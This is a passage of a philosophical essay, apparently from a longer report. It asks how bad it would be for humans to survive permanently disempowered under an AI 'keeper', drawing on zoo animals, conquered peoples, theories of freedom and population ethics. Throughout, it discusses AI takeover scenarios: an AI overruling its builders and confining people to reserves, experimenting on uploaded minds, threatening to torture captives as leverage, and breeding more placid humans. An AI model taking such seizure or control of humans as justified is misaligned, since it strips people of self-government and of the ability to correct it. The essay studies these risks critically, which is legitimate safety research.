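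Part of this result has held up. In *Stereotypic route-tracing in captive Carnivora is predicted by species-typical home range sizes* (2016), Kroshko, Clubb and colleagues repeated the analysis with more data and stricter quality checks. Species with large ranges again paced more. Species that chase their prey over long distances also paced more, although that finding rests on few species. But range size no longer predicted infant deaths, and the researchers could not tell whether the earlier result or their own was wrong.

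They also found that a species' daily travel distance no longer predicted pacing once they accounted for range size. This suggests that wide-ranging animals miss something about living over a large area other than the walking, though they could not identify what. An animal that does not pace may still be unwell, since some stressed animals become inactive instead.

The comparison with people is loose. Many people live happily in small flats, and nobody knows whether humans resemble snow leopards or polar bears in this respect. But the more general finding that animals can still need an activity after it has lost its original purpose seems likely to apply to people too. Many people who have enough money still want to do work that matters to someone, and people with plenty to eat still hunt and garden. A keeper that provided everything could leave such needs unmet, though it might find ways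 to meet them.

Animals can even live longer while their bodies age faster. Half of zoo king penguins live past about 20.7 years, compared with 13.5 years for wild ones. But *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* finds that chemical markers in the penguins' DNA suggest that zoo birds age faster. Zoo birds still live longer because many wild birds die of causes other than ageing, such as predators and hunger at sea.

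### No use for humans

Nearly all the worst treatment of animals involves using them, which is the basis of the most hopeful argument against these comparisons. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov argues that factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of processes that extract something valuable from them. A technologically mature AI, one that had developed almost every possible technology, would have no use for human labour or bodies, so it would have no reason to put people in harmful conditions.

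Nesov argues that the species people now let die out are hard to save, because nobody notices the danger, people fail to coordinate, or the animals cause damage. An AI with an overwhelming advantage would have none of these problems, and it could keep humans safe and comfortable with very few resources. It would only need to care slightly, which Nesov compares to the reluctance most people would feel to let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die when saving it was easy and completely safe. He concludes that if current AI development continues and soon leads to AI that can develop technology without human help, humans will probably be permanently disempowered but have a good quality of life.

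Livestock outweigh wild mammals about 14 to 1, and factory farming is probably the largest source of suffering that humans impose on animals. An AI with no use for people would have no motive to treat them this way. But the case of horses shows that uselessness can also remove the main reason to keep a population going. Later horses were spared a lot of hard labour, but millions fewer were born.

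Usefulness is not the only motive for harm. People have bred pugs and bulldogs with such flat faces that many struggle to breathe, because they liked how the dogs looked. Affection combined with unlimited control over breeding was enough to cause this harm. An AI that liked humans could similarly change them to suit its tastes, as Soares fears. The argument about usefulness also applies only to a mature AI, since weaker systems might still have a use for human workers or hostages during a takeover.

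A commenter on Nesov's post objected that humans have treated indigenous peoples and endangered species badly, so AI systems trained on human data might be no better. Another replied that people do make some effort to save species, and that a similar share of an AI's resources would be enough to save humanity. Current spending supports the reply. By common estimates, the world spends somewhat over $100 billion a year on protecting nature, around a thousandth of world output. An AI might need only a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive, which is a millionth of that share. Conservation still often fails because people and wildlife compete for the same land, but an AI that could reach other stars would face much less competition of this kind.

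Another commenter called the predicted outcome a fragile balance, because AI systems that valued humans slightly less would let them die, and systems that valued them slightly more would share real power. The balance looks less fragile when measured in resources. Sparing humans might take only a trillionth of an AI's resources, and even if the AI gave them a thousandth, they would have almost no share of the future. Humans would survive without power anywhere between those two figures, which is a billionfold range.

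Nesov accepts that a sufficiently stingy AI might let everyone now alive die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. Someone who valued an endangered species but not its individual members might treat it the same way. The condor programme put each bird's survival first only because each of the 27 birds mattered to the species. If an AI could recreate humans at will, the species would not depend on any living person, and people would need a keeper that cared about them as individuals.

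### Creatures that can object

Humans kept by an AI could tell it what was wrong. Zoos took decades to learn that hard floors damage elephants' feet, whereas people with sore feet would complain the same day. If the AI wanted the humans in its care to do well, their complaints would make this much easier, and it might avoid many of the failures of zoos.

But being able to object helps only if the keeper cares about the objection. People can tell that a screaming pig is distressed, and they slaughter pigs anyway. Understanding could also make things worse for humans. People in a reserve would know what they had lost, whereas a gorilla presumably does not know that its species depends on human decisions. And since people can organize a revolt and build weapons, a keeper that they could still threaten might restrict them far more tightly than zoos restrict gorillas.

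Conquered peoples are the closest case in which the weaker party could understand what was happening and object. In the nineteenth century, the United States confined many Native American nations to reservations. An 1868 treaty promised the Black Hills to the Sioux, but Congress took the land in 1877, three years after prospectors found gold there. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934.

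This history doesn't fit well with Nesov's argument, because he attributes the poor treatment of conquered populations to their usefulness. That explains slavery and forced labour, but settlers in the American West mostly wanted Native Americans' land and had little use for the people on it. Native Americans were harmed because they were in the way, as Christiano fears humans might be in a war between AI systems.

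The history also shows that objecting can eventually achieve something, and that a loss of power that must have looked permanent in 1900 was partly reversible. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the Sioux compensation for the Black Hills, which came to more than $100 million. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land back. Native American nations now run their own governments and courts on many reservations. The Native American population, which had fallen below 250,000 by 1900, is now in the millions, partly because more people identify as Native American.

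Native Americans recovered some power in a society that had courts, elections and many citizens who came to think the conquest was wrong. They could vote, sue, marry into the majority and appeal to principles their conquerors claimed to hold. Humans under an AI keeper could make such an appeal only if the AI held some principle that counted in their favour, and they would have no votes or courts to enforce it.

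## What could be wrong with a comfortable life under keepers

Conquered peoples usually had obvious grievances, such as hunger, stolen land and broken treaties. People under a kind and capable keeper might have none. Suppose they are healthy and safe, live long lives among people they love, and say they are happy when asked. The keeper wishes them well and rarely interferes. If something is still wrong with their situation, it must be something that good food, medicine and company cannot fix.

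### Living by permission

People living under keepers might lack freedom. The philosopher Philip Pettit traces his idea of freedom to ancient Rome, where being free meant not being a slave, and a slave with a lenient master was still a slave. According to Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, one agent dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices more or less at will, whether or not it ever does, and freedom is the absence of such domination. In his example, an employer who could fire a worker for airing political views lets the worker speak freely at election time, but the worker still speaks only by permission.

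A rival view counts people as free to the extent that nobody interferes with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that, on this view, a slave who studies his master's moods and learns to stay on his good side becomes freer, because he suffers less interference. He is better off, but it seems strange to call him freer when the master can still whip him on a whim. Residents who learned what pleased their keeper would be in much the same position.

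Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's account of freedom against the hope that people would be fine under a superintelligence as long as it was friendly. A friendly AI that acted only in people's interests would still be like a benevolent dictator. Even if it consulted people and did as they asked, Sparrow argues, they would be free only if they could stop it when its reasons failed to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. It could harm people if it wanted to, so they would depend on its will even if it never wanted to. To leave them free, it would have to be incapable of turning against them, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a limit into it.

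People can lose this kind of freedom without noticing. Pettit says that people are unfree if someone else has power over their basic choices, even if they only learn of it afterwards. The people living under Tegmark's protector god would therefore be unfree even if they were sure it didn't exist.

One reply is that most people have always lived under powers they could not check, including kings, landlords, husbands and secret police, and many still do. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), at the end of 2025 74% of the world's population lived in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005, and only 7% lived in liberal democracies. If a reserve is unacceptable because its residents are unfree in Pettit's sense, most human lives have been unacceptable too.

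Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, goes further and argues that nobody can be free in this sense. He imagines a slave with three kind masters, none of whom is strong enough to interfere alone, though any two could together. Simpson argues that the slave still does what he wants only with their joint permission, since only their goodwill protects him, and on Pettit's view goodwill does not make anyone free. But everyone in society is in this position. A Dalit man, from the group once called "untouchable", might draw water from a village well after all his neighbours have sincerely given up caste. Only their own convictions stop them from joining together to attack him. A president's guards could likewise join together to attack the president.

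Lovett and Pettit dispute Simpson's conclusion in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. Simpson considers and rejects one possible defence, which is to count only agents who could interfere by their own decision while everyone else's intentions stayed the same. Under this narrower definition, the reformed villagers would not dominate the man at the well, because any one of them who turned on him would find no helpers. A single keeper would still dominate the reserve's residents, because it needs no help. If there were several keepers, each strong enough to block the others, the residents would be like the slave with three masters, who is better off than a slave with one.

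Domination also comes in degrees, and a keeper's power over the residents would be more complete than a king's over his subjects. Kings needed soldiers and taxpayers, and they eventually died. A peasant could sometimes run away to a town, while the residents have nowhere to go and their keeper may never die. Still, people have always lived under unchecked power, and a life under it can be well worth living. Few people would say that medieval peasants would have been better off never existing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats freedom from domination as one good among others. On that view, its absence makes the reserve worse than self-rule, but not worse than death.

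Some people who would resent human overseers may find a machine's power less degrading and think of it as more like the weather. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the deeper wrong is subordination, which means ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. He holds that only individual human beings can be subordinate or superior in this way, and only if they are aware of the difference in power. On his account, an AI keeper would not make the residents anybody's inferiors, although being subject to its power could still be objectionable.

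### When nothing needs doing

A second worry is that the residents would enjoy their lives but achieve little. Philosophers usually discuss this using Robert Nozick's experience machine. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the machine can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, and once inside you will not remember having plugged in. You could seem to write a great poem or bring about world peace. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy supply the machines to everyone, so nobody outside needs your help. In two studies, 84% and 71% of participants preferred reality, and many philosophers took such reactions as close to proof that more matters in a life than how it feels from the inside.

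Life in a reserve differs from life in Nozick's experience machine because the residents' friends, marriages and gardens are real. A closer match is the "result machine" in the same book, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which would bring about in the real world whatever result you wanted. Nozick found such machines disturbing because they would live people's lives for them. In the reserve, a doctor could treat patients whom the keeper would have cured anyway, and a farmer could lose a crop without anyone going hungry.

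The evidence from the experience machine has weakened considerably since philosophers began testing it. In a 2010 experiment, Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking students to suppose they were already in a machine and could leave. In one version, their real life was in a prison, and only 3 of 24 chose to leave. In another, he said only that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, and 59% chose to stay. If people simply valued reality, most should have left in the second version. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard attributes the usual refusal to plug in partly to status quo bias, an unwarranted preference for keeping things as they are, and partly to risk aversion.

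Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove status quo bias. He asked students to advise a stranger called Boris instead of choosing for themselves. In one version, Boris had already spent half his life in a machine without noticing when he was switched in or out, so neither choice would preserve the status quo. In an early test, about 60% of 124 students said Boris should connect, compared with 48% of 93 who read a version without this history. Weijers concluded that the least biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter.

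These experiments have problems too. De Brigard's groups were small, and Weijers reports another researcher's objection that leaving the machine also meant losing everyone the participants knew. Participants who chose to stay may have done so out of loyalty to their friends rather than bias. The machine no longer seems to provide a quick proof that achievement or reality matters for its own sake, although either may still matter.

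The results also suggest that some of the horror outsiders feel at the idea of a reserve may be a preference for the life they already have. People raised in the reserve might feel the same horror at the thought of leaving it.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) argues instead that people could still have purposes when nothing needed doing. He imagines a "solved world" in which machines do everything better than people. He calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy. Deep redundancy affects private life as well. There would be little practical point in exercising if a pill kept you just as fit, or in decorating your own house if a machine could predict better than you which colours you would like.

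Bostrom argues that a good deal would remain:

- Life could be intensely pleasant.
- People could spend their time absorbed in things worth appreciating, such as beauty or ideas.
- They could do activities for their own sake.
- They could adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they get a ball into a hole using only clubs.
- They could have purposes that come from their ties to other people and to traditions. If you promised a dying friend that you would tend her garden, or your daughter wants a song written by you, a machine can't do it in your place.

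Most of this could survive under a keeper. People with perfectly obedient machines would also lose necessary work, but they could decide to leave themselves something to do, for example by keeping machines out of classrooms or parliaments. Residents could do so only if the keeper agreed. The keeper would also have taken away self-government, which is one of the purposes best able to survive in a solved world because, like the promise to the friend, it is a task nobody else can perform on a people's behalf.

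### What the residents' contentment can show

Residents who say they are happy may have adjusted what they want to what they can get. People often do this, and philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen, in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), cites a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a terrible famine. About 48% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Sen thought the widows had stopped expecting anything better.

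IEET's *Freedom* sets out an argument by Pettit that uses the same phenomenon. If being free meant only that nothing frustrated your wishes, prisoners could become free by learning to want whatever the warden allowed. That is absurd, so freedom must involve more than having your wishes satisfied.

A keeper could influence residents much more than a warden could, because it might control their schools, stories, medicines and perhaps genes. Their contentment is therefore weaker evidence that their lives are good. Suppose, with invented figures, that we think the residents' lives are as likely to be bad as good, and that 95% of people with good lives say they are content. If only 30% of people with bad lives say so, hearing it from one resident raises the probability that life there is good from 50% to 76%. If a skilful keeper could increase that 30% to 90%, the probability would rise only to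 about 51%. The resident may be telling the truth about how she feels, but nearly everyone in the reserve would feel content whether their lives were good or bad.

The reply is that parents, advertisers and neighbours shape everybody's wants all the time, and that adapting is often wise. Someone who gives up hope of a sporting career at 30 and comes to love coaching has not been fooled. Dismissing what people say they want is also dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Isaiah Berlin's warning about rulers who coerce people in the name of their "real" wishes, and an outsider who told contented residents that they really wanted something else would be taking a step towards such coercion.

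This reply is right that adaptation alone doesn't discredit a preference. It matters more whether whoever shaped the preference had an interest in the outcome, and whether the person would keep it after learning how it arose and seeing the alternatives. A keeper does have an interest in residents liking their confinement, because contented people cause less trouble. It would also control what they learned and which alternatives they saw. The first generation would probably be the most credible witnesses, because they could compare the reserve with their earlier lives, though they would be attached to those lives.

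A keeper might also find it easier to change people than to satisfy them, even without editing genes. Suppose it let only the most placid 38% of each generation have children. If placidity followed a normal distribution, those parents would average about one standard deviation above the mean of their whole generation. If children inherited three-tenths of that difference in every generation, the average would rise by three standard deviations in ten generations. The typical resident would then be more placid than all but about one in 740 of the people who first entered the reserve.

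Such people might live pleasant lives, but it isn't clear that their ancestors would accept them as a continuation of humanity. If they would not, the reserve would have become a slow extinction, close to Soares's prediction that an AI would replace humans with versions it liked better. Humans have changed a great deal by themselves, and calmer people could still write poems and raise children, but this change would be suspicious because its purpose is to make people easier to keep.

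### No remedy if the keeper changes

The residents' welfare also depends on the keeper's motives not changing. In 1769 the scientist and clergyman Joseph Priestley made a similar point about the lightly governed American colonies, arguing that the power that let England take one penny from the colonists also let it take their last. Sparrow adds that insecurity does harm even if the keeper never mistreats the residents, because it is hard to make plans while worrying about how a superior will react, and people may spend their lives trying to please it.

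Critics of this idea of freedom, perhaps beginning with William Paley in 1785, say that this insecurity is all that is wrong with domination. If so, a keeper that was certain to stay kind would remove the whole problem. Pettit disagrees, because people with a reliably kind master still have a master. A real keeper would be a worry on either view, because nobody could be certain that it would stay kind. In tests of the experience machine, about a third of those who refused to plug in rejected some part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. The researcher counted this worry as a mistake because the story assumes that the machine is reliable, but the residents of a reserve would have no such guarantee about their keeper.

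Designers might try to make a keeper's motives permanent. Sparrow points out that this creates another danger, because people's idea of what is good for them could drift away from the keeper's fixed one. Rules that suited the first residents might not suit their great-grandchildren, but the keeper would still apply them.

Human institutions are not very secure either. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005, and report that the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. A mind that never wanted to change its aims could easily be more stable than any constitution. But countries can recover. About 70% of the autocracies that begin to democratize succeed, although only 18 countries are now democratizing.

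An example with invented numbers shows how much the ability to recover from bad rule matters. Suppose a keeper has a 0.1% chance each year of turning against the residents, and never turns back. Suppose a self-governing people has a 2% chance each year of falling under bad government and, once it has, a 4% chance each year of getting rid of it. In the long run, the self-governing people will be well governed about two-thirds of the time. The keeper does better at first, but the chance that it is still kind falls to about two-thirds after 400 years and 14% after 2,000. The example leaves out the risk that a self-governing people destroys itself, which could reverse the result.

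People can safely put themselves in someone's power if they control the terms. In an example from Pettit, retold by Simpson, someone trying to drink less gives a friend the key to the alcohol cabinet and asks the friend to return it only with 24 hours' notice. The friend restricts the drinker without dominating them, because the drinker set the terms. An AI that governed people on terms they could enforce would be like the friend, but people with that power over their keeper would not be a remnant.

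### Limits on numbers, movement and development

Even a perfectly predictable keeper might restrict people severely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary community where known and fairly applied rules govern every detail of life. Nobody there is at anyone's mercy, but few people would want to join, so people must value having choices as well as being free from masters. Pettit counts moving house and access to material resources among the choices a person needs to flourish, and a reserve would probably limit both.

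A cap on population is the limit most likely to affect private life. A reserve of fixed size must eventually balance births and deaths, so if its keeper cured diseases and people lived longer, fewer children could be born each year. Suppose the population stays at three million. With an average lifespan of 80 years, about 37,500 children would be born each year, and more than a fifth of the population would be under 18. If people lived for 1,000 years on average, there would be only 3,000 births a year, and fewer than 2% of people would be under 18. Couples could still have two children each, but they might wait centuries for permission, and most streets would have no children.

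The keeper would also have a strong reason to stop people from building another AI. A strict ban might cover powerful computers and much of modern science, which depends on them. Researchers could still work by hand, but they might suspect that the keeper already knew the answers.

Limits set by keepers might make little difference to daily life, since people have always lived within limits. Nobody alive today can leave the solar system, national borders stop many people from moving, and most people will never make a scientific discovery. If the reserve were the whole Earth, as in Bales's example of AI systems that take the rest of the galaxy, its residents might never reach the boundary. But people today can work to push back natural limits, and their descendants may succeed, while a keeper can hold its limits in place however hard people try. The larger loss may be the future that humans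 would have built beyond the boundary, and the size of that loss depends on the value of the lost cosmic endowment.

### Remnants worse than extinction

So far, this section has assumed a kind and competent keeper. The worst outcomes require a keeper that has a reason to keep people alive but cares little about how they live, or cares in the wrong way, because an AI that did not care whether humans existed would have no reason to keep them alive in misery.

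**Neglect** could follow if the keeper wanted humans to exist but didn't value their welfare. It might hold people in sealed shelters with only enough food and space to keep their numbers up, and ignore an epidemic unless it threatened the whole population. They would be unable to migrate, smuggle food or rebel, as people in a famine usually can. A keeper determined to preserve every human might not even let them die.

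The keeper might experiment on humans if it wanted information. An AI spreading through space might expect to meet other beings shaped by evolution, and humans would be among the few available examples. It could study humans to learn about those beings, much as researchers experiment on monkeys because monkeys resemble people. Uploads would make this easier, because the keeper could run the same mind thousands of times under different conditions and then erase it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the term "mind crime" for harm done to minds inside a computer.

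**Threats** against the residents could be useful to a keeper that doesn't care about humans if a rival AI or an alien civilization does. The keeper could demand resources from the rival and threaten to torture the residents if it refused. Suppose the threat has a chance *q* of working, gains the keeper *G* if it works, and loses the keeper *c* if it fails and is carried out. The threat is worth making when *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*c*. Hurting captives would take a powerful AI almost no resources, so *c* could be tiny. If *c* is a millionth of *G*, the threat is worth making even when its chance of working is only slightly above one in a million. A rival's concern for humans could therefore put them in danger unless the rival was known to refuse all such demands. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) suggests giving an AI an extra concern about something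 harmless, so that anyone threatening the AI would target that instead.

Nesov argues that a mature AI would have no use for people, which is a good reason to doubt that it would farm or enslave them. It is a weaker reason to doubt that it would experiment on them or threaten to harm them, because information and bargaining power might stay useful after human labour had lost its value. But a mature AI could perhaps get its information without making anyone suffer, and many powerful agents might learn to ignore threats. These outcomes therefore seem much less likely than extinction or the survival of a small population in tolerable conditions, though nobody has a good way to estimate how much less likely.

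Terrible outcomes could still matter because of how bad they are. Let *g* be how much better than extinction a good remnant is, *b* how much worse a terrible one is, and *p* the chance that a surviving remnant turns out terrible. Survival is then better than extinction on average only if *p* is less than *g*/(*g* + *b*). If the terrible outcome is as bad as the good one is good, *p* must be less than 50%. If it is 100 times as bad, perhaps because the keeper copies suffering uploads, *p* must be less than about 1%.

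### Could a keeper govern better than people do?

Human self-rule has a poor record. Governments have started world wars, run death camps and built enough nuclear weapons to wreck civilization. Nord and colleagues report that torture of political opponents grew substantially worse in 33 countries in 2025. A keeper that ended war, torture and hunger would do enormous good. Many people alive today didn't choose their current rulers either, and for them the keeper would be a better ruler. A villager living under a brutal militia might gladly accept one.

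Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, defends the idea in a direct reply to Sparrow. He imagines a humanity that uses a friendly AI to live in endless luxury, becomes corrupt and fearful, and decides to attack every alien civilization that might threaten its comfort. In one future the AI cannot act against humanity's interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves sentient life everywhere. In the other the AI can, and it stops the attack. Only the second AI dominates humanity, yet the second future is clearly better. Luck concludes that people should want what he calls optimal freedom rather than as much freedom as possible. Optimal freedom is the most they can have while a good agent remains able to step in when stepping in is right.

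He supports this with two comparisons. If Sparrow's argument worked, it would also show that people should not want a perfectly good God to exist, since such a God could interfere with them at any time and they could not stop it. Yet many people do want such a God to exist, whether or not they believe in one. The second comparison is with parents, who could not raise their children well without having power over them that the children can't check.

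Both comparisons are weaker than the story about the aliens. Luck defines God as good, but people would have to find out whether an AI is good. Luck accepts that adults are not like children, and parents' power ends when their children grow up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even good families improved when the law gave children rights, so a relationship can be valuable overall and still be better with less unchecked power in it.

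The story about the aliens is harder to answer, but it supports only an AI that can veto atrocities, not one that keeps people in a reserve. Such an AI could leave people in charge of everything else, much like Tegmark's gatekeeper. Sparrow could answer that an AI strong enough to stop all of humanity could also do anything else it liked, so only its own restraint would keep it from taking total control. He would be right about its power, but living under a veto would still be very different from living under total control.

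A keeper's rule would be better than human self-rule only if the keeper judged what is good for people better than they do, including on questions where they disagree with it and with one another. Its judgement would have to stay better for as long as it ruled, because people could not correct it. It would also have to do more good by ruling than by advising, since a wise AI that people could overrule might deliver most of the medicine and prosperity and much of the peace while leaving them free. This last condition is the most doubtful in ordinary politics and the most plausible when people are about to do something irreversible, such as start a nuclear war. Luck says he is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent, and Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets.

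People would also need some way to know all this before they gave up power. In an AI takeover, the keeper would seize power before they could find out. It might have a good reason, such as stopping an imminent war. But the residents would have only the keeper's account of that reason, and would be relying on the judgement of a system whose first major decision was to overrule its builders.

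## How bad each outcome is under different ethical views

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He ranks them in that order, from best to worst, and asks whether the loss is greater between peace and the smaller war or between the smaller war and the larger one. With today's population of about 8 billion, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion people and the larger one would kill 80 million more, so if only deaths count, the first loss is 99 times as large as the second. Parfit thought most people would also say the first loss is greater, but he believed the second was very much greater.

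Parfit's reason was how much history would be lost. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that possible history were a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. He expected classical utilitarians to agree with him because of the lost happiness, and people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness to agree because of the science, art and moral progress that would never be achieved.

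The comparison works only if the survivors of the smaller war recover. Parfit did not state this, but *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, a podcast write-up from Hear This Idea, adds the assumption that the remaining 1% eventually rebuild civilization to some equivalent level.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the public a version of the question with 80% dead instead of 99%. Among British participants who put the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the step to extinction was the larger one. That rose to 50% when the researchers reminded people that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future, and to 77% when they said this future would be better than today in every conceivable way. In a US sample, the figures were 19%, 39% and 67%. Many people therefore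 seem to share Parfit's view once they think about the future, and more do when that future is good. None of these versions described survivors who could never recover.

### When the survivors cannot rebuild

Suppose an AI takeover kills 99% of people and keeps the other 80 million on a reserve forever. The survivors would have descendants, and perhaps good lives, but they would not build the civilization that Parfit thought extinction would prevent. Most of the loss he attributed to extinction would therefore occur when humanity permanently lost control, even if the takeover killed nobody.

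How much is lost if humanity survives but is disempowered depends on how much of the future the survivors lose. Bostrom's conservative estimate of humanity's potential is at least 10¹⁶ future lives, which assumes a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, with lifespans of a century. Because this estimate excludes space travel, survivors who kept the Earth could still have all of those lives, while extinction would prevent them.

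The argument that losing control would be nearly as bad as extinction therefore depends on the value of settling space. In 2003 Bostrom argued that every delay in settling space wastes an astronomical amount of potential. He assumed that an average star could support 10 billion people and that the local supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10¹³ stars, which gives 10²³ people alive at once. But because the resources will last for billions of years, he concluded that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point. Survivors who had only the Sun would have one ten-trillionth of the supercluster's stars.

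People compared domination with extinction during the Cold War, when they debated whether it was "better to be red than dead", that is, to live under Soviet rule than to die in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) thought the slogan was too narrow a basis for an argument against nuclear deterrence, perhaps most importantly because it ignored the effects of a nuclear war on future generations. Counting those generations made nuclear war look much worse, since Soviet rule could end and the people born after it could be free. The Soviet Union did collapse five years later. If humanity were controlled by an AI that never died or weakened, future generations would also exist, but they would be as powerless as the first generation under its control.

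### Four futures in numbers

A simple calculation illustrates how large the difference between the two steps can be. Let a good future in which humans direct the whole cosmic endowment be worth 1, and extinction followed by a worthless AI civilization be worth 0. If the endowment is the 4 billion reachable galaxies that Nesov cites in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, with 100 billion stars in each, it contains 4 × 10²⁰ stars.

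On the total view, value rises in proportion to resources, because twice as many stars can support twice as many good lives. A remnant with a billionth of the endowment is worth 10⁻⁹ as much as a future with all of it. A remnant confined to the solar system has one star out of 4 × 10²⁰, so it is worth 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ as much.

| | Loss when humans lose control | Further loss if the remnant dies out |
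|---|---|---|
| **Remnant with a billionth of resources** | 0.999999999 | 0.000000001 |
| **Remnant in the solar system** | Almost exactly 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ |

In the first row, losing control is about a billion times as bad as the extinction that might follow it. In the second, it is about 400 billion billion times as bad.

The numbers in the right-hand column are small only because they are compared with such a large number, and the remnant still matters a great deal. A billionth of the endowment is four galaxies, which could hold 500 billion times the present population at 10 billion people per star. On the total view, the deaths of that many people would be far worse than anything that has ever happened.

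A person-affecting view gives a different answer. *The Worseness of Nonexistence* describes an idea that attracts many people, that one state of affairs can be better or worse for someone than another only if that person exists in both. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, gives the example of a third child Roberts could have had but didn't. It is hard to see whom that decision harmed. If it harmed nobody, then it may also harm nobody if 10²³ possible people never get to live around distant stars.

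Suppose that only the 8 billion people alive now count, and that each would get 1 unit of value from a good human-directed future, for a total of 8 billion units. Suppose also that life in a remnant is nine-tenths as good, because people have lost freedom and fear that the keeper may change. If the takeover kills nobody, the remnant is worth 7.2 billion units. Losing control removes 0.8 billion units of value, and extinction removes a further 7.2 billion, nine times as much. It makes no difference whether the remnant has four galaxies or one star, since one star gives 8 billion people far more than they need.

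However, a takeover would probably kill many people even if humanity survived; Greenblatt's estimates imply about 35% in those cases. The surviving population is then worth about 4.7 billion units, so losing control destroys 3.3 billion units of value and extinction destroys another 4.7 billion. The additional loss from extinction is still larger, but no longer by much, and most of the loss from losing control now comes from deaths.

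This view also implies that if the residents of a reserve stopped having children and the last of them died peacefully in old age, there would be little to regret except whatever the residents themselves minded. Some of the view's supporters will dislike this implication. Antinatalists go further. As Roberts explains their position, people would be obliged to choose extinction over survival even if all the additional people would be happy and would make nobody else worse off. For antinatalists, a remnant that dies out is better than one that lasts, and humanity filling the galaxies may be the worst outcome.

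### If more resources matter less and less

Many people reject both of these positions. They think future people matter, but find it hard to believe that a civilization with four galaxies has only a billionth of the value of one with four billion. They might say that most of what is worth doing can be done in the first few galaxies, and that the rest add more of the same. If so, value still rises with resources, but more and more slowly.

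One way to model this is to let value rise with the square root of resources, so that a hundred times as many stars are only ten times as good. A much stronger version uses a logarithm, so that each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of value. Let *x* be the resources a civilization has, *X* the whole endowment, and *u* the unit in which resources are counted. Its value is then

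log(1 + *x*/*u*) / log(1 + *X*/*u*),

which is 0 with no resources and 1 with all of them. The choice of unit matters, because it decides where the slowing begins. The table tries two units: one star, and the 800 gigawatts that Yudkowsky estimates the bodies of everyone alive run on.

| How value rises with resources | Remnant with a billionth | Remnant in the solar system |
|---|---|---|
| **In proportion** | 0.000000001 | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
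| **Square root** | 0.00003 | 0.00000000005 |
| **Logarithm, unit of one star** | 0.56 | 0.015 |
| **Logarithm, unit of 800 gigawatts** | 0.74 | 0.42 |

A figure above 0.5 means that the remnant keeps more than half of the value, so extinction is the larger loss. With the square root, the figures are far below 0.5. With the logarithm, extinction is the larger loss for the remnant with four galaxies, whichever unit is used. For the remnant in the solar system, losing control is still the larger loss, though the two are fairly close with the 800-gigawatt unit. Survival therefore matters more than keeping control only if extra galaxies matter enormously less, not just somewhat less.

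The views also disagree about which projects are worth doing. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover, and half of takeovers leave some humans alive with a billionth of resources. One project would lower the chance of takeover by one percentage point. Another would not change that chance but would raise the chance that humans survive a takeover from 50% to 60%.

| View | Gain from preventing takeover | Gain from improving survival |
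|---|---|---|
| **Total view, in proportion** | 0.01 | 0.00000000002 |
| **Square root** | 0.01 | 0.0000006 |
| **Logarithm, unit of one star** | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| **Only people alive now** | 0.007 | 0.012 |

The last row uses the version in which takeover kills 35% of people. On the total view, the prevention project is 500 million times better, and no realistic difference in difficulty could make up for that. In the bottom two rows, the survival project is about 60% better, but that advantage would disappear if the survival project turned out to be twice as hard.

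Slowly rising value has its own problem, which Parfit found when he considered limiting the value of having more people. He reported that most of us believe quantity has value, but only up to a limit within any one period. Hardly anyone would put a similar limit on how bad it is for more people to suffer. If 10²³ people were alive at once and one in every ten billion lived in unrelieved misery, ten trillion people would be miserable, over a thousand times the present population. Because only the value of the good lives is limited, with enough people the whole civilization comes out worse than nothing, although almost everyone in it is happy. Parfit thought this absurd and concluded that we should drop the limit on the value of good lives, because a limit on the badness of suffering would be implausible.

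Someone who accepts the limit and agrees that large civilizations are dangerous for this reason would have grounds to prefer a small, happy remnant to a humanity that settles the galaxies. They probably did not want the limit to support that preference.

If the limit on value applies to each period separately, how long humanity lasts still matters. If a small population has the full value for each century it lasts, the main loss for a surviving remnant would be a shorter future. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, while some other stars should last for trillions, so an AI that could move the remnant to a longer-lived star would prevent much of that loss.

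### Carlsmith's final premise

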